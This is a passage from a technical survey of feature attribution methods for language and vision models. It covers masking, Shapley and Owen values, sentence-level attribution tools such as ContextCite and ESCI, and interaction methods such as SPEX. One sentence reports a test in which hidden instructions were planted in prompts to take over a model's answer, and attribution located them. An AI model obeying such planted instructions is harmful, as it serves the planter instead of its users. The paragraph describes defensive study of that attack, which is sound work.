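The repeated-token proof compares texts of different lengths, which LIME and KernelSHAP don't have to do because they explain one text at a time. If they replace removed tokens with mask tokens, every masked copy is as long as the original.

At a fixed length, a transformer can be exactly additive. Suppose it attends equally to every position and its output is the average of n word weights wᵢ. If the mask token has weight m, then masking word i changes the output by (m − wᵢ)/n, regardless of which other words are masked, so scores of (wᵢ − m)/n predict every masked output without error. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent any SLALOM, which includes this case because a SLALOM with equal importances is a plain average.

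The result depends on the stand-in. The example below uses the text "perfect good film", with invented weights of 3 for "perfect", 1 for "good", and 0 for both "film" and the mask token.

| Kept alongside "film" | Output with mask tokens | Output with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "perfect" | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| both words | 1.33 | 1.33 |

With mask tokens, the effects of the two words add up exactly. With deletion they don't, because 0.50 + 1.50 is 2, not 1.33. Blocking attention to removed tokens has the same effect as deletion here, since the remaining tokens share all the attention.

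A word that is positive on its own can also score negative under deletion. "Good" produces a favourable output alone, but removing it from the full text raises the output from 1.33 to 1.50, because "good" pulls down the average. Leemann and colleagues partly overlook this when they reduce SLALOM's two scores to one, u · e^s, which they present as proportional to the effect of a small change in a token's weight. Their own derivative is a(u − F), which compares the token's value u with the output F for the whole text. In this example, the derivative is negative for "good", while u · e^s is positive.

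Trained transformers don't attend equally to every position, and masking one token changes the attention that others receive, so their outputs on masked inputs will rarely be exactly additive. But the proof doesn't show how large the deviations are for a single text, so it isn't enough to support Leemann and colleagues' conclusion that additive explanations can't describe transformers well. Their experiments are better evidence for that conclusion.

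### From scores to predictions about nearby inputs

Even scores that add up correctly can lead users to the wrong conclusions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers two common ones. The first is that a positive score means increasing the feature would raise the output, which a loan applicant might assume when deciding what to change. The second is that a score near zero means the model is insensitive to the feature, which a hospital might assume when checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

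The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness**: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity**: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. The plain gradient and leave-one-out are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

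The user picks a feature and a range around its current value, and tries to decide between two possible behaviours of the model within that range, such as rising and falling. A decision rule may use the attribution scores in any way but has no other information about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues measure its worst-case probability of being right under each of the two behaviours. These probabilities are its specificity and sensitivity, and the theorem states that

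specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1, because it is right half the time in either case. The theorem requires that the baseline include values outside the chosen range, and that the possible models include functions that behave as specified within the range and vary freely outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

Two models with one feature each show the idea. Let the feature's baseline be 0 and its current value 2. The first model is f(x) = x/2. The second rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1.5 and then falls with a slope of −1. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising x to 2.5 increases the first model's output to 1.25 and reduces the second's to 0.5. The gradients at 2 are 0.5 and −1, which distinguish the models. Bilodeau and colleagues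 prove that the gradient reliably shows how the output responds to a change in the feature if the change is small enough.

The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often attributions fail in the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, drawing a at random from a normal distribution. For a certain range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gave the wrong direction at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight datasets of tables and images, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to chance. The image tests used single pixels, which usually have tiny effects, and none of the networks was a transformer.

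Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to arbitrary groups of features, so grouping doesn't avoid the problem. A score for a whole image region can correctly measure the region's share of the output without showing how the output would change if the region became slightly brighter.

The theorem doesn't make such scores wrong. They measure contribution, while the user is asking about sensitivity or some other local behaviour. The theorem also doesn't directly cover masking, because a word is either present or masked, with no range of nearby values. It would cover integrated gradients on a token's embedding.

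A hand calculation shows that a similar problem exists for masking. Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither of two words and +1 with both, and has the same output for either word alone. The Shapley value of each word is then always +0.5, but its removal effect varies:

| Output with either word alone | Shapley value of each word | Removal effect of each word |
|---|---|---|
| −1 ("never fails") | +0.5 | +2 |
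| +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +2 | +0.5 | −1 |

A positive Shapley value therefore doesn't guarantee that removing the word would lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model on inputs changed to test it. Testing the effect of masking one word takes a single extra run, which seems hard to improve on. Attribution is more useful when there are too many possible changes to try and someone needs a summary of them.

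### When single scores are good enough

Single scores may still describe one model well on inputs close to one text, and the three theorems don't rule this out. A defender of single scores could accept all three results and reply that nobody expects a summary to be right about every subset, every length and every possible model.

Leemann and colleagues' own data give some support for this reply. They trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial reviews of about 15 words, with labels that followed an additive rule, and then fitted surrogates to the models' outputs on new reviews. SLALOM had a lower squared error than a linear surrogate in all 12 comparisons, by between 11% and 72%. But the linear surrogate's error was only 0.20 to 0.51, while the published word weights imply that the true log odds in that dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If the transformers' outputs varied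 about as much, a single weight per word missed less than a tenth of the variation. They don't report the variance of the transformers' outputs, however, and real reviews are more complicated than random lists drawn from ten words.

A test of whether single scores suit a particular use should measure their errors on the changes that matter for that use. For a reader who wants to know which few words decided a classification, those might be masks that remove up to a tenth of the text. As with R², the test should use fresh masks and report errors separately for each number of removed tokens. It should also compare the scores with a prediction of no change, because all-zero scores can look accurate, as in the nine-feature example. It should include a surrogate that uses the same number of scores but assigns some of them to groups. If that surrogate doesn't predict noticeably better, there is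 little reason to give up the simpler explanation.

A cheaper check looks at pairs. For tokens i and j, compute

v(N) − v(N without i) − v(N without j) + v(N without both)

The result is zero if the effects of removing the two tokens add up. For "never" and "fails" it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3, three times the output for the full sentence. Checking every pair in a 100-token text takes 5,051 runs of the model, compared with 200 for neighbouring pairs only.

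The pair check can still miss redundancy among three or more features. If three sentences in a document state the same fact and the model needs only one of them, removing any one or two has no effect, so every pair check is zero, even though removing all three would change the answer.

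## How are phrases, sentences and image regions scored?

We can score a group by adding up its members' scores or by scoring the whole group as one unit, and the two can give very different results. In the "never fails" example, the leave-one-out effects add up to 4, but removing both words together lowers the output by only 1. The words add 3 to the output when they appear together, and leave-one-out counts that 3 twice because removing either word removes it. Redundancy causes the opposite error. When three sentences state the same fact, their leave-one-out effects can add up to 0, far less than the effect of removing all three.

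Summing is convenient because it works with any token-level method. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) defines a group's score as the sum of its features' scores. If every feature belongs to exactly one group, the group scores add up to the same total as the individual scores. But if scores can't be negative, sums favour long groups. Suppose a sentence of 40 words has an attention weight of 0.01 on each word, and a sentence of 10 words has 0.02 on each. The sums are 0.4 and 0.2, so the longer sentence ranks first, but averaging would put the shorter one first.

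### Shapley values for groups

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, set out how to compute Shapley values with groups in place of single features. For g groups that don't overlap and together cover the input, the score of group Gᵢ is

φ(Gᵢ) = (1/g) Σ_T [v(T with Gᵢ) − v(T)] / C(g − 1, |T|)

where T runs over all collections of the other groups and |T| is the number of groups in T. The model only sees inputs in which each group is either complete or absent, which saves a great deal of computation. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, give the example of 50 features in five groups. An exact calculation then needs 32 subsets instead of 2⁵⁰.

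A small example shows how these scores differ from sums. Suppose a model answers a question only if its prompt contains three particular sentences, so the output is 1 with all three and 0 otherwise. Sentences 1 and 2 are in document A, and sentence 3 is all of document B.

| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, added up | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
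| Removal of whole documents | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of sentences, added up | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley values of documents | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The output here is a single product, x₁x₂x₃. If we write a value function as a polynomial, the Shapley value divides each term equally among the units that contribute to it. The product involves three sentences but only two documents, so document B gets a third of the total when we score sentences and half when we score documents.

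Regrouping one part of the input can therefore change another part's score. Splitting document A into its two sentences lowers document B's score from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither B nor the model has changed. Splitting or merging two units can affect a third only if some term involves all three. B's removal effect stays at 1 however we divide the rest, because it compares the full input with the input without B.

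Jullum and colleagues prove that group Shapley values equal the sums of individual ones if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because their value function estimates missing features from the remaining ones. It isn't needed if a fixed stand-in, such as a mask token, replaces the missing features. When the group values and the sums differ, Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sums, which take longer to compute and aren't the Shapley values of the groups. But a group's sum has the advantage of not depending on how we group the other features. *Shapley Sets* (2023) avoids the disagreement by putting features that interact into the same group, so each group's Shapley value is its value on its own. This leaves the problem of finding such groups.

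Lin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a set of Shapley values, taken together, can move when the input changes slightly. The limit is proportional to the square root of the number of scores, so replacing 1,024 patches with 16 regions would reduce it to an eighth. The typical change it allows per score would stay the same, so the limit doesn't show that grouping makes individual scores more stable.

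### Owen values and Partition SHAP

Owen values score single features while taking the groups into account. As *Dimensions of Power* (2026) explains, each of the other groups joins as a whole, while the members of the feature's own group join one by one. In the three-sentence example, four of the six possible orders keep sentences 1 and 2 together. Averaging over those four gives 1/4 to each of these sentences and 1/2 to sentence 3. The scores of a group's members always add up to the group's own Shapley value, so we can score the features within document A without changing document B's score.

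Groups can also contain smaller groups. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) calls the result for such nested groups the Winter value, but software for explaining models usually keeps the name Owen. Partition SHAP uses a nested hierarchy in which each region divides into two. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write its calculation as

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

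where T is the region being divided, T₁ is the half that contains feature i, T₂ is the other half, and Q is what is already visible. When the division stops, each feature in the last region gets an equal share of v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q).

Suppose we divide a picture into left and right halves and then divide the left half into top and bottom. The top-left quarter's score is its average effect across the four combinations of including or leaving out the right half and the bottom-left quarter. Each run includes all or none of the right half, so we can't tell from these runs which part of it the top-left quarter's effect depends on.

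Each level of division doubles both the number of regions and the number of contexts for each region, so the number of model runs grows as 4^d for d levels. Reaching all 1,024 patches of a 512-by-512 image takes ten levels and on the order of a million runs. Partition SHAP therefore limits the number of runs. According to Rashid and colleagues, it always divides the region with the highest total score next. A region whose parts raise and lower the output by equal amounts may never be divided, and its pixels would then all get a score near zero.

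Owen values take less computation than Shapley values, which is a better argument for them than the one Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) give in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*. They object to the Shapley condition that a feature with no effect gets zero. Removing one pixel from a picture often changes nothing while its neighbours remain, so they conclude that the condition wrongly gives zero to every pixel in an important region. But the condition applies only if a feature has no effect in any subset. With three redundant sentences, removing any one has no effect, yet each gets a Shapley value of 1/3 because it has an effect when the other two are missing.

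### Regions of an image

LIME usually divides an image into superpixels, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes as groups of pixels with similar colours and edges. Superpixels are smaller than most objects. LIME fixes them before scoring, so if one covers both a dog's ear and the wall behind it, the two share a single score however many times LIME runs the model.

XRAI, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead starts with many overlapping regions of different sizes. It computes integrated gradients for every pixel, then ranks the regions by repeatedly selecting the one that adds the most attribution per unit of new area. Dividing by area prevents large regions from ranking highest just because of their size, but the scores are still sums over pixels, so they may not match the effect of covering a region on the model's output. Other methods take their regions from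 a segmentation model, which outlines whole objects or their parts.

Partition SHAP's image version cuts rectangles in half along their longer side, without regard to what the picture shows. Rashid and colleagues replace the rectangles with a tree built from the picture itself. They start with single pixels and repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions for which this quantity is smallest:

(sum of squared colour ranges) × area × √perimeter

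All three factors refer to the merged region, so small, compact areas of uniform colour merge first. The tree depends only on the picture, but the model's outputs determine which branches the method explores. A single cut can follow an object's outline, so the method usually needs fewer cuts to isolate the object. Rashid and colleagues report that the method converges faster and matches object outlines more closely than rectangular cuts do, and the 20 participants in their user study preferred the resulting maps.

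User preference and agreement with object outlines are evidence that a map is plausible. A map made of regions that follow visible edges will look precise even if the model relies on only a corner of the object. Zhou and colleagues build coarse regions with edge detection and use attribution scores to help merge the finer ones, so their regions depend partly on the model. They report better results than other SHAP variants and criticise rectangles and SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, for cutting objects apart or joining unrelated areas.

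### Phrases built from words

Early work on phrases mostly concerned text classifiers. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2019) starts with single words and merges neighbours into longer phrases. It scores each phrase by splitting a network's internal values into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else, which requires rules for each type of network. Sampling and occlusion, or SOC (Jin and colleagues, 2020), masks a phrase and measures the effect in many versions of the sentence, with the surrounding words drawn from a language model. This makes the score depend less on any one context.

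HEDGE (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) instead starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts it where the two sides interact least. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) consider this more practical for long texts than building up from words. They also note that HEDGE works only for classification, because it measures the margin between classes. All three methods can produce a tree of scores. For "never fails", a tree can show −1 for each word and +1 for the phrase, which a flat list of word scores can't.

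A grammatical parser can also supply the phrases. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) parses a generated response into nested phrases and computes Owen values for them to divide a reward for the whole response among its parts during training.

### From sentences to words

Scoring every word in a long prompt takes many model runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose MExGen, which scores large units first and then divides only the most important ones. For a prompt with 40 sentences of 25 words each, leave-one-out needs 1,000 masked runs to score every word. Scoring the sentences instead takes 40 runs. Splitting one sentence into its words then leaves 39 sentences and 25 words to score in the second round, which brings the total to 104 runs.

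MExGen uses a parser to find sentences, phrases and words. It can score them with leave-one-out or with one of two other methods:

- **L-SHAP** estimates Shapley values but removes only units near the one that it is scoring.
- **C-LIME** fits a linear surrogate to a limited number of masked copies, for example ten per unit, with only a few units removed from each.

When the model's token probabilities are available, MExGen measures the average log probability of the original answer. Otherwise it compares the new text with the original, for instance using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. This lets MExGen explain free-form answers. Earlier methods needed a list of candidate outputs in advance, according to *TextGenSHAP* (2023), which adapts Shapley values to text generation with long documents.

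Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries (XSUM and CNN/DM) and on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD). They removed up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored units, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. Higher values are better, but only results within a row are comparable.

| Data and model | Partition SHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
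|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/DM, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/DM, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that C-LIME consistently did best, but L-SHAP tied with it in one row of their results and beat it in another. The choice of units may matter as much as the scoring method. On DistilBart, even leave-one-out with MExGen's sentences and phrases did much better than Partition SHAP, and the more elaborate methods improved little on it. But on Flan-UL2, Partition SHAP beat leave-one-out on both datasets.

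The two-stage approach is still in use. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen with L-SHAP to three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and divides only the top-ranked sentence into words. This saves the most computation but carries the most risk, because important words in other sentences never get their own scores.

### Sparse fits over sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score the sentences of a prompt with even fewer runs. Their method deletes random sets of sentences, each with probability 1/2, and records the probability p that the model would still produce the original statement. It then finds the weights wᵢ and constant b that minimise

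Σ over runs [log(p/(1 − p)) − b − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where zᵢ is 1 or 0, as in LIME's surrogate. The logarithm converts probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1, to a scale without limits. The final term pushes most weights to exactly zero.

In one example, ContextCite used 32 runs for a prompt with 98 sentences. Those runs can't determine 98 independent weights, so the method works only if just a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this assumption on summaries and question answering. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two, and they usually found only a few. The assumption is riskier for a statement that draws on an entire report.

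Random deletion also helps when sentences are redundant. If three sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out gives each of them a score of zero, but one in eight random masks removes all three. Lin and colleagues note that an equally weighted linear fit over all subsets gives the Banzhaf value, which is a feature's average effect over every combination of the others. Without the final penalty term, each of the three sentences would therefore get a quarter of the total effect.

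Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity on three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. ContextCite matched or beat all of them with only 32 runs. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. One test measured how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions, which favours ContextCite because it is fitted to random deletions. The other measured the effect of deleting the one, three or five top-scoring sentences. When only one sentence is deleted, leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method, so ContextCite can at most equal it.

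Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted hidden instructions in prompts to take over the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This test is useful because the correct source is known, though an instruction that takes over the entire response is an unusually strong signal. In ordinary text, a high score identifies a sentence that led the model to make a statement, but that sentence may not support the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that such scores still help when a model has misread its source, because they can lead us to the misread sentence.

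### Sentence scores without running the model

ContextCite needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) introduced ESCI, which learns from a model's prompts and responses alone. ESCI first trains a small network to give each prompt and response pair a number, called an energy, that is low when the two belong together and higher when they are mismatched. Some mismatched pairs combine parts of different conversations, and others use responses from people or other models.

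A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen response sentence. Its training minimises

E(selected, target) − E(rest, target) + λ × amount selected

where E is the energy. The selected sentences should fit the target, the remaining ones should not, and the selection should be small. After training, ESCI explains a response without running the original model again.

This speed has a drawback, because a prompt sentence can fit a response without having influenced it, for example when the model had already learned the fact. Periodic training on responses to masked prompts can bring the energies closer to the model's behaviour, but Rezaee and colleagues treat it as optional on standard benchmarks. They describe ESCI's scores as observational, not causal.

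The faithfulness test had models write biographies from lists of facts. It then generated new text from the selected facts alone and from the remaining facts, and measured how much of the target sentence was preserved in each case. The difference is the faithfulness gap, and a higher gap is better. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B under three measures of preservation: whether the new text implies the target sentence, how similar the two are in meaning, and how probable the target remains.

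| Method | Implication | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using only generated text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between fact and response | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Scores requested from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Scores requested from Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

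ESCI comes close to LIME on implication but is far behind on the other two measures. Rezaee and colleagues treat implication as the main test because the others reward copied wording. That is reasonable for free-form writing, but word matching still matters when the task is to turn a list of facts into prose.

The gap also depends on how many sentences a method selects. A random half of the facts should do as well as the other half on average, giving a gap of zero. The random baseline's strongly negative scores therefore suggest that it selected far fewer than half, which makes it too easy to beat. Huang and Chan's correction for Soft-NS, which makes every method keep the same share of the input, would also help here.

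The results for a second model, Gemma-2-9B, look better but deserve caution. On implication, the amount that survives is exactly 0.180 higher than for Llama from the selected facts and exactly 0.060 higher from the remaining facts, whether the method is ESCI, LIME, word matching or Gemini. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so the figures add little independent evidence until someone reproduces them. They also contradict the claim that ESCI beats the models' own explanations, since Gemma's explanations had a gap of 0.289 and ESCI's had a gap of 0.228.

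Training ESCI takes about 20,000 model queries. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that LIME, at 1,000 queries per prompt, would use as many after 20 prompts. But their prompts average about 15 sentences, so leave-one-out would need only 16 queries per prompt and would take 1,250 prompts to reach the same total. Leave-one-out might need repeated queries because generated text varies randomly, which would lower that number.

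### What larger units leave out

Larger units require fewer model runs and make masked inputs more natural. Deleting a sentence usually leaves grammatical text, whereas deleting a word often doesn't. The remaining text can still be odd. For example, if the deleted sentence introduced a person, a later "she" may refer to nobody, which alone could change the output.

However, a sentence's score doesn't show which parts of the sentence mattered. In "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", the two halves may cancel out, giving the sentence a score near zero, as if the model had ignored it. A coarse-to-fine method would then never divide it. Dividing a few low-scoring sentences as well is a precaution that takes little extra compute. Larger units also tend to have larger effects because they contain more text, so it helps to compare a paragraph's effect with that of other passages of the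 same length.

It isn't clear that people want phrase scores as well as sentence scores. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no significant preference between sentence scores and a mixture of sentence and phrase scores. Someone checking where a summary's claim came from may need only the sentence, but a developer who suspects that a classifier reacts to a particular word needs scores for individual words. The developer may also need to know whether that word affects the output on its own or only in combination with others.

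## How are interactions between features found and scored?

A group's total effect is the amount by which the whole group changes the output. Its interaction is the total effect minus the effects of its smaller subsets. For "never fails", the total effect is 1 and each word alone has an effect of −1, so the interaction is 1 − (−1) − (−1) = 3.

A group's total effect and its interaction can have opposite signs. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, discuss a film review that contains the words "bad" and "awful". Suppose, with invented values, that each word alone lowers the output by 2 and both together lower it by 3. The total effect is −3, but the interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, because the second word lowers the output by only 1 when the first is already present. A saliency map that coloured the pair by its interaction would therefore mark two negative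 words as positive. To avoid this, Tsang and colleagues use interactions to decide which features to group, and total effects to score the groups.

### Testing every pair

The Archipelago method measures the interaction of each pair twice, once with all the other features present and once with all of them masked, and averages the squares of the two results. Each measurement can detect interactions that the other misses. For example, if any one of three sentences is enough for the model's prediction, each pair has an interaction of 0 when the third sentence is present and −1 when it is masked. If the model needs all three, the interaction is 1 when the third is present and 0 when it is masked.

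Archipelago runs the model 10,102 times for a 100-token text, then merges overlapping pairs, so if A interacts with B, and B with C, all three form one group. The resulting groups don't overlap, but a chain of small interactions can join words that have little to do with each other. The method can also miss interactions among larger sets that appear only when some features are present and others masked. Tsang and colleagues assume such interactions are unlikely. Archipelago is still used as a baseline, for example in *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for sets of interacting features in image classifiers.

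### Averaging over contexts

Interaction indices deal with the same dependence on context by averaging. Let S be a set of s features, and T a set of other features that are present. The interaction of S in that context is

Δ(S, T) = Σ_L (−1)^(s − |L|) v(T ∪ L)

where L runs over all subsets of S. For a pair, this is the four-term difference used above. Three common scores are:

- **Möbius coefficient**: the value of Δ when every other feature is masked.
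- **Banzhaf interaction index**: the plain average of Δ over all possible contexts T.
- **Shapley interaction index**: the average of Δ over contexts of the same size, averaged again over the sizes.

The Möbius coefficients are the coefficients of the value function when it is written as a polynomial. All three scores for "never fails" are 3 because the example has no other features to average over.

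Faith-Shapley instead extends KernelSHAP's surrogate, with the same weights, to include one term for every set of features up to a chosen size. *Faith-Shap* (2022) proves that only these weights satisfy extended versions of the four Shapley conditions.

A model that outputs 1 when four features are all present, and 0 otherwise, shows how far the scores can differ:

| Score | Each feature | Each pair | All four |
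|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shapley with pairs | −0.2 | 0.3 | no term |

The Faith-Shapley scores add up to the output, since 4 × (−0.2) + 6 × 0.3 = 1. But each feature gets a negative score even though adding a feature never lowers the output. The negative scores only offset the pair scores, so they are meaningless on their own.

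Computing such scores for every set of up to d features, out of n in total, requires listing all the sets, and the number of sets grows roughly as n^d. With 100 features, there are about 79 million sets of up to five. Kang and colleagues note that benchmarks for these methods used at most 20 features.

### SPEX

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to avoid the list, on the assumption that only a few interactions are large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports this assumption, reporting that most interactions in the language models it examined were close to zero. SPEX searches for the large ones in the Fourier transform of the value function:

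v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

Every set T has a coefficient F(T), which is added if S contains an even number of T's members and subtracted if S contains an odd number. For "never fails", the coefficient is 3/4 for the pair and −1/4 for each word and for the empty set. With both words present, the sum is −1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, the correct value.

The Banzhaf interaction index of a set of s features is its coefficient multiplied by (−2)^s, so the pair's index is 4 × 3/4 = 3. Each nonempty set's squared coefficient is its contribution to the variance of the output over random masks. The pair contributes 9/11, or 82%, of that variance, so separate scores for the two words cannot reach an R² above 0.18.

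The search has five steps:

1. SPEX draws eight random sets of features and uses each as a switch that flips its members between present and masked. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masks.
2. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, and every coefficient F(T) falls into exactly one of them. If large coefficients are rare, many sums contain just one.
3. SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a few extra features flipped. This reverses the sign of F(T) if it flips an odd number of T's members. If a sum contains only the coefficient for "never fails", flipping "never" changes it from 3/4 to −3/4, but flipping "acting" changes nothing. The pattern of signs over many such repetitions identifies the members of T.
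4. Smaller coefficients in the same sum can corrupt some of the signs. SPEX therefore chooses its flips from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, and runs a standard decoder on the signs.
5. It subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other sums that contain it, which may expose further large coefficients, and repeats the decoding until it finds no more.

The code takes only about 5 log₂ n repetitions, whereas flipping one feature at a time would take n. In its basic form, the decoder is guaranteed to work if the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in T is at most five. It can therefore find a pair even if three signs are wrong, but it is guaranteed to find a set of five only if every sign is right. SPEX runs the procedure with three different groups of switches, so it takes about 25,000 model runs for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000.

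Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, using DistilBERT, and on two sets of 100 questions, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting information in a paragraph. On long inputs, SPEX reached an R² up to about 20% higher than methods with one score per feature. On short inputs, it did about as well as the best indices that list every interaction. The running time of those indices rose steeply with input length.

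SPEX was also used to investigate an error by GPT-4o mini. In a modified trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. Rewording the problem without this combination would test that explanation directly.

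### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by using another regularity, that when a set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large ones too. To measure this, they ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until R² exceeded 0.9, and listed the sets with the largest coefficients. For each set, they calculated the fraction of its subsets with one feature fewer that were also on the list. This fraction consistently averaged above 80%.

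That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because a single feature counts as fully supported whenever the empty set is on the list. For example, a list of the empty set, 80 single features and 19 pairs made up of other features would score 81%. But Butler and colleagues also checked whether each set could be built from the empty set by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate set also on the list. Nearly 100% could, while the example list would again score only 81%. This is good evidence for the pattern, but it comes from DistilBERT and CLIP, two fairly small encoders, not from large generative models.

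ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree splits the masks by one feature at a time, and boosting adds up many trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. After a tree splits on an important word, a further split can easily reveal a second word that matters in combination with it.

The Fourier coefficients of a tree follow from its branches. Suppose a tree splits the "never fails" masks first on "never" and then on "fails". In each branch, the method takes the average of the two outputs and half their difference:

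| Branch | Output without "fails" | Output with "fails" | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" masked | 0 | −1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| "never" present | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

It then does the same with the two branches. The coefficient of the pair is 3/4, half the difference between 1/2 and −1. The other combinations give the three coefficients of −1/4. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps only the largest ones. About 200 were enough to match the fit of the full set.

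Butler and colleagues varied the number of masks between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n, which gives the following ranges:

| Data | Model | Features per input | Inputs | Model runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 20 | 4,096–36,864 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3 | 64–128 sentences | 50 | 768–7,168 |
| DROP | Llama 3 | 256–512 words | 50 | 4,096–36,864 |
| MS-COCO captions | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 60–85 patches and words | 50 | 709–4,358 |

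The Llama models have 8 billion parameters in the main text but 3 billion in the appendix, so it is unclear which size produced the results.

Butler and colleagues mainly compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, the penalised linear fit that ContextCite also uses. On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher, and the gap grew with more masks. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Fitting the trees takes time, so the overall speed-up was only about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP. The researchers left out Shapley values because their R² had been below zero in earlier tests. Much of that failure may come from the bias of testing on uniform masks.

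ProxySPEX's trees did worse on artificial functions with large interactions but no interactions among subsets of the same features. If a model responds only to an exact combination of five words, and to none of its parts, ProxySPEX could therefore miss the combination even if SPEX could find it.

### Pairs of words and image patches

Models such as CLIP and SigLIP-2 convert an image and a text into two vectors and measure their similarity. The obvious question is which words match which parts of the picture, and one score per token can't answer it. FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fits a surrogate with a score eᵢ for every token and eᵢⱼ for every pair:

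g(S) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The sums include only tokens and pairs that are present in S. FIxLIP chooses the scores that minimise

Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(n − |S|) [v(S) − g(S)]²

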